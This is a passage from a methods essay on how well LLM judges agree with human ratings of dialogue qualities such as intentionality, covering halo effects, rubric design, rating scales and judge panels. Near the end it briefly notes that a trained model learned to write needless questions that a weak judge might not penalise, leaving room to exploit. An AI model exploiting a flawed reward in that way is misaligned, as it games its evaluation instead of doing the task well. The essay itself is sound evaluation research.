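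Giving a judge criteria also doesn't guarantee that its verdict follows from them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) checks this by using a regression to predict a judge's overall verdict from its scores on each criterion. R², the share of the variance in verdicts that the regression explains, was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes the rest of the variance to influences outside the rubric, but random variation in the verdicts would also lower R².

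### One impression behind several scores

Psychologists have long known that people who rate several qualities of the same person or text let an overall impression influence all the ratings, a tendency called the halo effect. A judge strongly prone to this effect might give a friendly, well-written reply a high score for intentionality even if it misses the speaker's point.

An early study, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), found that GPT-3.5's scores for SummEval summaries on the four dimensions correlated with each other much more strongly than the human ratings did. A model's scores for one dimension could correlate better with human ratings of a clearly different dimension. The researchers also damaged texts in ways that should affect only one dimension, and found that even GPT-4 confused the dimensions.

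A halo effect can produce a modest correlation for intentionality even if the judge never considers the speaker's purpose. Suppose the judge gives each reply one score for both semantic similarity and intentionality, and this score correlates at 0.55 with human ratings of similarity. If human ratings of the two dimensions correlate at 0.62, and the judge's score is related to human intentionality ratings only through similarity, its correlation for intentionality will be 0.55 × 0.62, or 0.34, which matches Claude's figure.

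More recent evidence suggests that judges may be no worse than people in this respect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese essays got separate scores for five competencies. To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. If the prediction errors for different competencies rise and fall together, the judge's impression of one competency has probably affected its scores for others.

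The planned comparison was between the judges' halo on the Portuguese exam and trained human raters' halo on the English one, and the judges appeared to have as much halo as people or more. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same exam, the result reversed, and no judge had more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats whether judges have more halo than people as an open question.

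Asking for each score in a separate call halved the halo effect, probably because a model that writes several scores in one answer can base later scores on earlier ones. Separate calls can't stop the text's overall quality from influencing each score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judged one criterion at a time in its main experiments to avoid halo effects.

Gandhi and colleagues used a separate call for each dimension, so a halo effect is a less likely explanation for their result than in many other studies. If people and Claude had both rated every dimension from one overall impression, the four correlations should also have been about equal. The 50 samples allow a more direct check. Claude's intentionality scores should correlate better with human ratings of intentionality than with those of the other three dimensions. If they match the ratings of similarity or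 style more closely, Claude was probably scoring something other than intentionality.

### Understanding an intention and scoring it

To score intentionality, a judge has to recognise what the speaker is trying to do and then decide how well the reply does it. It could fail at either step. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that a model's ability at a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task, so a model that can't recognise irony would be a poor judge of ironic replies. Even a model that recognises irony may not use this knowledge when it gives a score.

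The interviews with teachers offer some evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. A language model inferred that the interviewer was astonished, and people agreed with it, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the inference down. Because a model other than the judge made the inference, this doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have made it itself.

How researchers query a model can change how much it appears to understand. *(RSA)²* (2025) tested ways of using a language model to assign probabilities to the possible meanings of a remark. The speaker was being ironic in 25 test scenarios and literal in another 25. A basic version gave the correct ironic meaning an average probability of 0.48, while versions that also considered whether the speaker might be using a figure of speech gave it more than 0.8. The model therefore had the knowledge needed to recognise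 the irony, but the basic procedure didn't make full use of it.

Despite the improvement, the other versions did worse than the basic one on literal remarks. The basic version gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.95, while the best of the others gave it only 0.77. An instruction to look for hidden meanings could similarly lead a judge to find irony in sincere replies. Any test of how well a judge understands intentions should therefore include speakers who mean exactly what they say.

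Larger models' results on irony also suggest that they can sometimes see past literal meaning. Eight of the eleven judges in the AltRA-Test study labelled irony about as well as an additional annotator would. But they only had to choose between "ironic" and "not ironic", whereas rating intentionality requires a judge to identify one purpose among many and then place the reply on a scale.

### Changing the context and keeping the words

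A correlation can't separate these explanations, because replies that differ in intention also differ in length, tone and vocabulary. An experiment can separate them better by changing the intention while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a different quality, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to sentences. Some changed how much a sentence claimed, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by deleting the word "may". Others changed only the format, register or word order. Three people compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. An edit counted as a real change only if most of them saw the intended difference.

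The researchers then calculated two figures for each judge:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of real changes after which the verdict changes

Neither S nor R is enough alone. A judge that gives every sentence the same score has an S of 1 but an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. To make the judges comparable, Chen and colleagues had them give graded scores and chose a cut-off for each judge at which S was at least 0.90.

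On average, the seven judges had an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319. R ranged from a worst of 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to a best of 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges detected 38% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases and 26% of those that made it sound more certain. They missed nearly four in five deletions of a cautious word such as "may", although human readers recognised most of these as real changes.

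Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might detect more. Some also used only a few grades, so they could detect a small change without changing their score. But because their verdicts stayed stable under harmless edits, these judges would have looked reliable in an ordinary consistency test.

The same method would suit intentionality if the researcher kept the reply word for word and edited the conversation before it instead. This can change what the reply implies because, as Grice noted, context alone can cancel an implicature. Sometimes changing one fact is enough. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), which tests whether models can infer intended meaning, gives the example of a listener who needs to know that there is a heater in the room and that the speaker usually likes it on.

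For "I've lost my voice", one version of the conversation might establish that the speaker wants to stay at the table all evening, so the reply serves its purpose well. In a second version, the speaker is hoping that someone will persuade them to sing later, and the reply gives the wrong impression. A third version would change only a harmless detail of the first, such as the name of the bar. The experiment could then run as follows:

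1. One panel reads the versions and says what the speaker wants to achieve and in which version the reply does this better. The researcher keeps the sets on which at least three quarters of the panel agree.
2. A second panel and the judge choose the speaker's purpose from a short list.
3. They also score the reply for intentionality and for fluency, with each version in a separate call or on a separate occasion.
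4. Half of the sets come with a one-line definition of intentionality, and the other half with a detailed rubric.

The second panel is necessary because the first one's agreement decided which sets to keep.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People disagree about the purpose until they learn more about the speaker | The text leaves out too much |
| People recognise the purpose, but the judge doesn't | The judge fails to understand the speaker |
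| The judge recognises the purpose, but its scores don't change under either rubric | The judge scores the literal wording |
| The judge's scores follow people's only under the detailed rubric | The short definition is too open |
| The judge's fluency scores change along with its intentionality scores | Halo |

To detect missing information, the researcher would include some versions that leave out a fact about the speaker and add it later. The reply is identical in every version, so its fluency scores should barely change, and people's fluency ratings show how much change is normal.

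The edited conversations should be about the same length and share about the same number of words with the reply. Otherwise, a judge could appear to understand the speaker when it is only responding to those differences. People should also write at least some of the conversations, because a language model might produce only situations that are easy for other language models.

Such an experiment doesn't need a very large sample to find a large gap, because each reply serves as its own comparison, which removes most of the variation between items. For example, with 50 sets that each used a different reply and situation, if people's scores changed in the right direction in 80% of sets and the judge's in 32%, the difference would be more than five standard errors.

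## What raises agreement on a weak dimension

A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of weak agreement. More raters won't correct a judge that scores politeness instead of purpose, and no prompt can supply a fact about the speaker that is missing from the conversation. Researchers also need to measure the effect of any change on fresh items.

### Five questions in place of one score

People and a judge may disagree because they understand "intentionality" differently. A rubric leaves less open if it replaces the single score with yes-or-no questions about the reply:

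1. Does the reply respond to what the other person was doing with their last remark, such as asking, inviting or complaining?
2. Can you pick the purpose of the reply from a short list, such as inform, refuse, console or tease?
3. Would someone in the speaker's position plausibly have that purpose?
4. Could the other person work out the purpose from the conversation so far?
5. Does every part of the reply fit that purpose?

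Suppose a friend says, "I didn't get the job." A rater might answer as follows, counting a missing purpose as "no" throughout:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. Do you want to come over?" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "There were four hundred applicants." | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Sorry to hear that. Have you fed my cat?" | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
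| "Many people apply for jobs." | no | no | no | no | no |

On a five-point scale, the replies about the applicants and the cat might both get a 3. The separate answers show that one is meant to console but could sound like "What did you expect?", while the other starts well but then changes the subject.

The answers to questions 1 and 5 are close to observable. The other questions still require a guess about what people want or understand, so the rewrite isolates the difficult part of intentionality, but that part is still difficult.

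Researchers should report agreement on each question, not just on the total. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.7 on four questions and at 0.1 on the fifth. If the answers to different questions are unrelated and vary equally, the totals correlate at 0.58. That would pass a cut-off of 0.5 even if the fifth question was the one the researcher cared about.

It also helps to word every question so that "yes" is the good answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion for medical chatbots that a response meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked a response consisting entirely of questions as meeting it. Claude correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but still gave the verdict "true".

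### Mixed results from splitting a rubric

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports the largest gain, with a judge that picked the better of two answers. On content generation, the judge's κ with experts rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when it had to grade both answers on every criterion before giving an overall verdict. On summaries, a version that showed the judge the criteria but asked for one decision raised κ only from 0.61 to 0.68. Part of the gain may be luck, because the paper compares several versions against the expert annotations and a different one did well on each task.

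Some of the apparent benefit of yes-or-no questions comes from random guessing scoring higher when there are fewer possible answers. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, dropped the "partly met" option from its criteria, and the judges' macro F1 with people (the F1 score averaged over the possible answers) rose from about 0.55 to 0.73. But random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common answers and 0.50 with two. If we rescale both figures so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, macro F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.46.

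The same caution applies to *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). On conversation turns that five people had labelled unanimously, the judge's agreement with them was 0.63 on a graded scale and 0.93 on a yes-or-no question. A yes-or-no answer also carries less information, so a reward based on one would leave many of the 16 replies to a conversation tied.

Other experiments found no clear benefit from splitting a dimension into smaller questions. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o judge how well chatbots followed instructions. Its τ with people was 0.536 when both gave a single score from 1 to 5, and 0.464 when both answered separate yes-or-no questions. Because the people's task changed along with the judge's, the gap doesn't prove that splitting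 did harm. Han and Kim presented existing rubrics as lists of smaller criteria and changed nothing else. The judges' τ with experts on SummEval fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a drop small enough to be chance, and their ρ with people on USR, a set of rated dialogue replies, stayed at 0.730.

### Rubrics that bring judges closer only to each other

Han and Kim then tried to fix the unclear criteria. Five judges scored a fifth of the items, and a language model that saw no human ratings rewrote the criteria they disagreed on most. Han and Kim tested the new criteria on the remaining items, which came from different articles and conversations.

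On SummEval, agreement between the judges (α) rose by 0.069 after the targeted repairs, while their τ with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. As a control, the model rewrote an equal number of criteria that it hadn't selected for disagreement. This barely changed agreement between the judges, but their τ with the experts was slightly higher than after the targeted repairs (0.516 against 0.494), a difference that could be due to chance. On USR and a set of medical conversations, no change met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance.

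Their explanation is convincing. Disagreement among judges suggests that people could read a criterion in two ways, but it doesn't show which reading the human raters used. After the rewrite, all five judges use the same reading, whether or not the raters used it. Han and Kim therefore suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear wording, and the original instructions or a few human ratings to decide what the wording should be.

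This makes agreement between judges a poor measure of success. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82 by giving them a fixed checklist, but left testing agreement with human experts for later work. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) has a more suitable design, which revises a checklist where people and models disagreed about studies of post-traumatic stress, then compares people with models on studies in other fields too.

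Researchers can also delete criteria on which judges disagree. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), such a filter raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, probably in part because it removed the hard questions. If applied to intentionality, it might well delete questions 3 and 4. The resulting score would be easier to reproduce but less informative about what the speaker meant.

### The rating scale

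People and judges may also use numbers differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models score 150 texts on three scales, with fractions allowed. They measured absolute agreement (ICC) between the average human score and the average model score:

| Texts | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150, from six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
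| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Answers to misleading questions | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0-to-5 scale, but its advantage is small. Its figure of 0.853 has a rough interval of 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the figures for both other scales. A paired comparison would be more precise, since all three scales were tested with the same texts and raters. Each of the last three rows has only 25 texts, and the 0-to-10 scale did best for chatbot answers.

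The values in the first row are also much higher than the others, probably in part because that row pools benchmarks with different average scores. Changing the scale is easy and worth trying if the judge is too strict or gives most items similar scores, but it can't help if the judge applies the wrong definition of the dimension.

### What the annotators knew

A judge may lack information the annotators had. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked judges whether an AI agent's response leaked private information or left out something it should have included. Some judges also saw how people had annotated other responses in the same scenario. With the most annotation context, the average κ with the reference labels rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.47 for omissions.

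These gains are among the larger ones for any remedy, and they occurred on subjective questions. But the remedy takes a lot of human work, because people must first annotate responses in every scenario. Gandhi and colleagues could have done this for 50 validation samples, but it would hardly have been practical for every conversation in training.

Human raters may also share conventions that the written criteria leave out. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings of learner essays in the top two levels, while the three main LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there. The paper suggests that the raters followed such conventions. But another model, Perplexity's Decider, used the same criteria and matched the human ratings about as often as one rater matched the others, so missing conventions can't fully explain the gap.

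For intentionality, the judge's prompt should include at least the earlier turns and speaker descriptions that the annotators saw, and any rulings on difficult cases. If the annotators also saw the person's real reply, the prompt should include it.

### One call per dimension

Asking each question in a separate call addresses the halo effect. In the instruction-following test by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o's agreement with people (τ) was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions in one call and 0.464 when it answered each in a separate call. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were almost the same. The models were heavily biased towards "yes" when they answered all the questions in one call.

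Using separate calls instead of one made much less difference on student essays and sometimes lowered agreement. For word choice, GPT-4o's τ was 0.439 in a single call and 0.452 in separate ones, but for the content of another set of essays it was 0.696 and 0.673. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reached the same main conclusions either way. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as single ones for the paper's three LLM judges, a modest increase for avoiding a result like 0.167. Gandhi and colleagues already used separate calls, so this change can't improve their 0.34.

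### Examples, reasoning and prompt optimisation

Scored examples can show a judge what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Huynh and colleagues added three examples and extra context to the essay rubrics and kept the calls separate. For word choice, this raised GPT-4o's τ to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. In the instruction-following test, where the examples came from different instructions with different questions, GPT-4o's τ rose only slightly, from 0.464 to 0.471.

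Larger comparisons have found little overall benefit from changing the prompt. Bavaresco and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on their 20 datasets and found no consistent improvement. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.45 on news summaries and fell from 0.78 to 0.67 on recipes. Those models date from 2024, but Omar and colleagues found much the same with recent ones. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 75 passed AltRA-Test with a plain prompt, 71 with examples and 71 with reasoning. On the open models they tried it with, GEPA, a method that optimises prompts automatically, had a slightly lower pass rate than reasoning (18.8% against 19.8%).

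If better prompting were the main thing missing, more of these judges should have passed, although pass counts can miss improvements that leave a judge below the threshold. Asking for an explanation also slightly lowered agreement in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, from 0.63 to 0.56 on the graded scale.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) did find that detailed instructions tend to make a judge's scores more consistent when the prompt changes.

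### Nine judges with two votes

Averaging several judges cancels their errors only if the errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset that Elangovan and colleagues also used. A hundred people had labelled each pair. Kohli applied the design effect to judges instead of clustered items, to calculate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

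effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a φ of 0.391, nine judges give a result of 2.18 and five give 1.96. Adding more similar judges could never raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Picking the best judge after seeing the results inflates its score somewhat, but probably not by 6.5 points. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

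For scores, a similar formula gives the correlation between people and the average of k judges:

r_average = r × √{k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]}

This assumes that each judge correlates with people at r, that any two judges correlate at c, and that all judges' scores have equal spread. On four sets of dialogues in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, average agreement between judges (quadratic-weighted κ) was 0.57 to 0.65, so 0.6 is a reasonable guess for c. If each judge correlated with people at 0.34 on intentionality, three judges together would reach 0.40, nine would reach 0.42, and no number of judges would reach 0.44.

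The same paper shows how strongly judges share mistakes. One of the models it tested, Jev, returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, three LLM judges repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. No jury in the study was significantly better than its most accurate member.

In *SLR-Eval* (2026), taking the majority of nine LLM judgments raised agreement with one human reviewer from 91.3% to 92.4% and with the other from 88.5% to 89.7%. There was little room for improvement, since the reviewers agreed with each other on only 89.6% of the criteria. A panel of judges is most useful when single judges are erratic. It can't correct an error that all of them make, such as taking a consoling remark literally.

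### Changing the human ratings

Some correlations are weak mostly because the human ratings are unreliable. If one person rated the 50 DailyDialog samples with a reliability of 0.45, adding two similar raters would raise the expected correlation from 0.34 to about 0.43 without changing Claude or the dimension. This requires 100 more ratings.

Training and adjudication can raise agreement further, but they may change what the ratings measure. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settles each disputed item, and the researchers revise the definition or the scale if disagreement persists. Most of the raters did not write the standards, so their ratings test whether other people can apply them.

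Suppose the annotators disagree about how to score the consoling reply "There were four hundred applicants." They might agree that a consoling reply loses a point if the friend could take it as criticism, which would clarify the dimension. They might instead agree to give full marks to any reply that addresses the last remark. This second rule would probably raise agreement much more, both among the annotators and with the judge, but it would turn intentionality into relevance, and the validation report would show only the improved correlation.

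A researcher can test whether the rulings have changed what the dimension measures by asking new raters to score about 100 replies using the original definition, without the rulings. If their ratings correlate at 0.9 with the adjudicated ones after correction for noise, the two procedures measure nearly the same thing. A corrected correlation of 0.5 means that raters who follow the rulings are scoring a different dimension.

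### When nothing helps

If the correlation stays low on new items, the researcher can drop the dimension, have people continue to rate it, or report the judge's scores with their uncertainty.

Dropping a weak dimension has no immediate downside, and it is usually the right choice when the judge's scores are used as a reward. But the remaining dimensions then have to represent overall quality. A good measure of intentionality should have penalised the needless questions and bracketed alternatives that the model trained by Gandhi and colleagues learned to write. A judge with a correlation of 0.34 might not have penalised them, and could have given the model something else to exploit.

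Having people rate the dimension preserves it but limits how many replies a project can score. Collecting three ratings for each of 16 replies to 1,000 conversations would take 48,000 ratings, which is more than most projects can manage. Collecting three ratings for each of 100 replies at ten points during training would take only 3,000.

It is reasonable to report a judge's scores on a weak dimension if they are only descriptive and nobody will use them to choose or train a model. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (2025), a study of artificial group conversations, used its judge at scale to rate whether speakers kept a consistent stance, the dimension with the highest agreement. It also reported the judge's scores for how stances evolved and stated that agreement was lower there. Readers need the judge's correlation with human ratings, the interval around that correlation, and the reliability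 of the human ratings. At a correlation of 0.34, getting a trustworthy average would still take nearly as many human ratings as it would without a judge.
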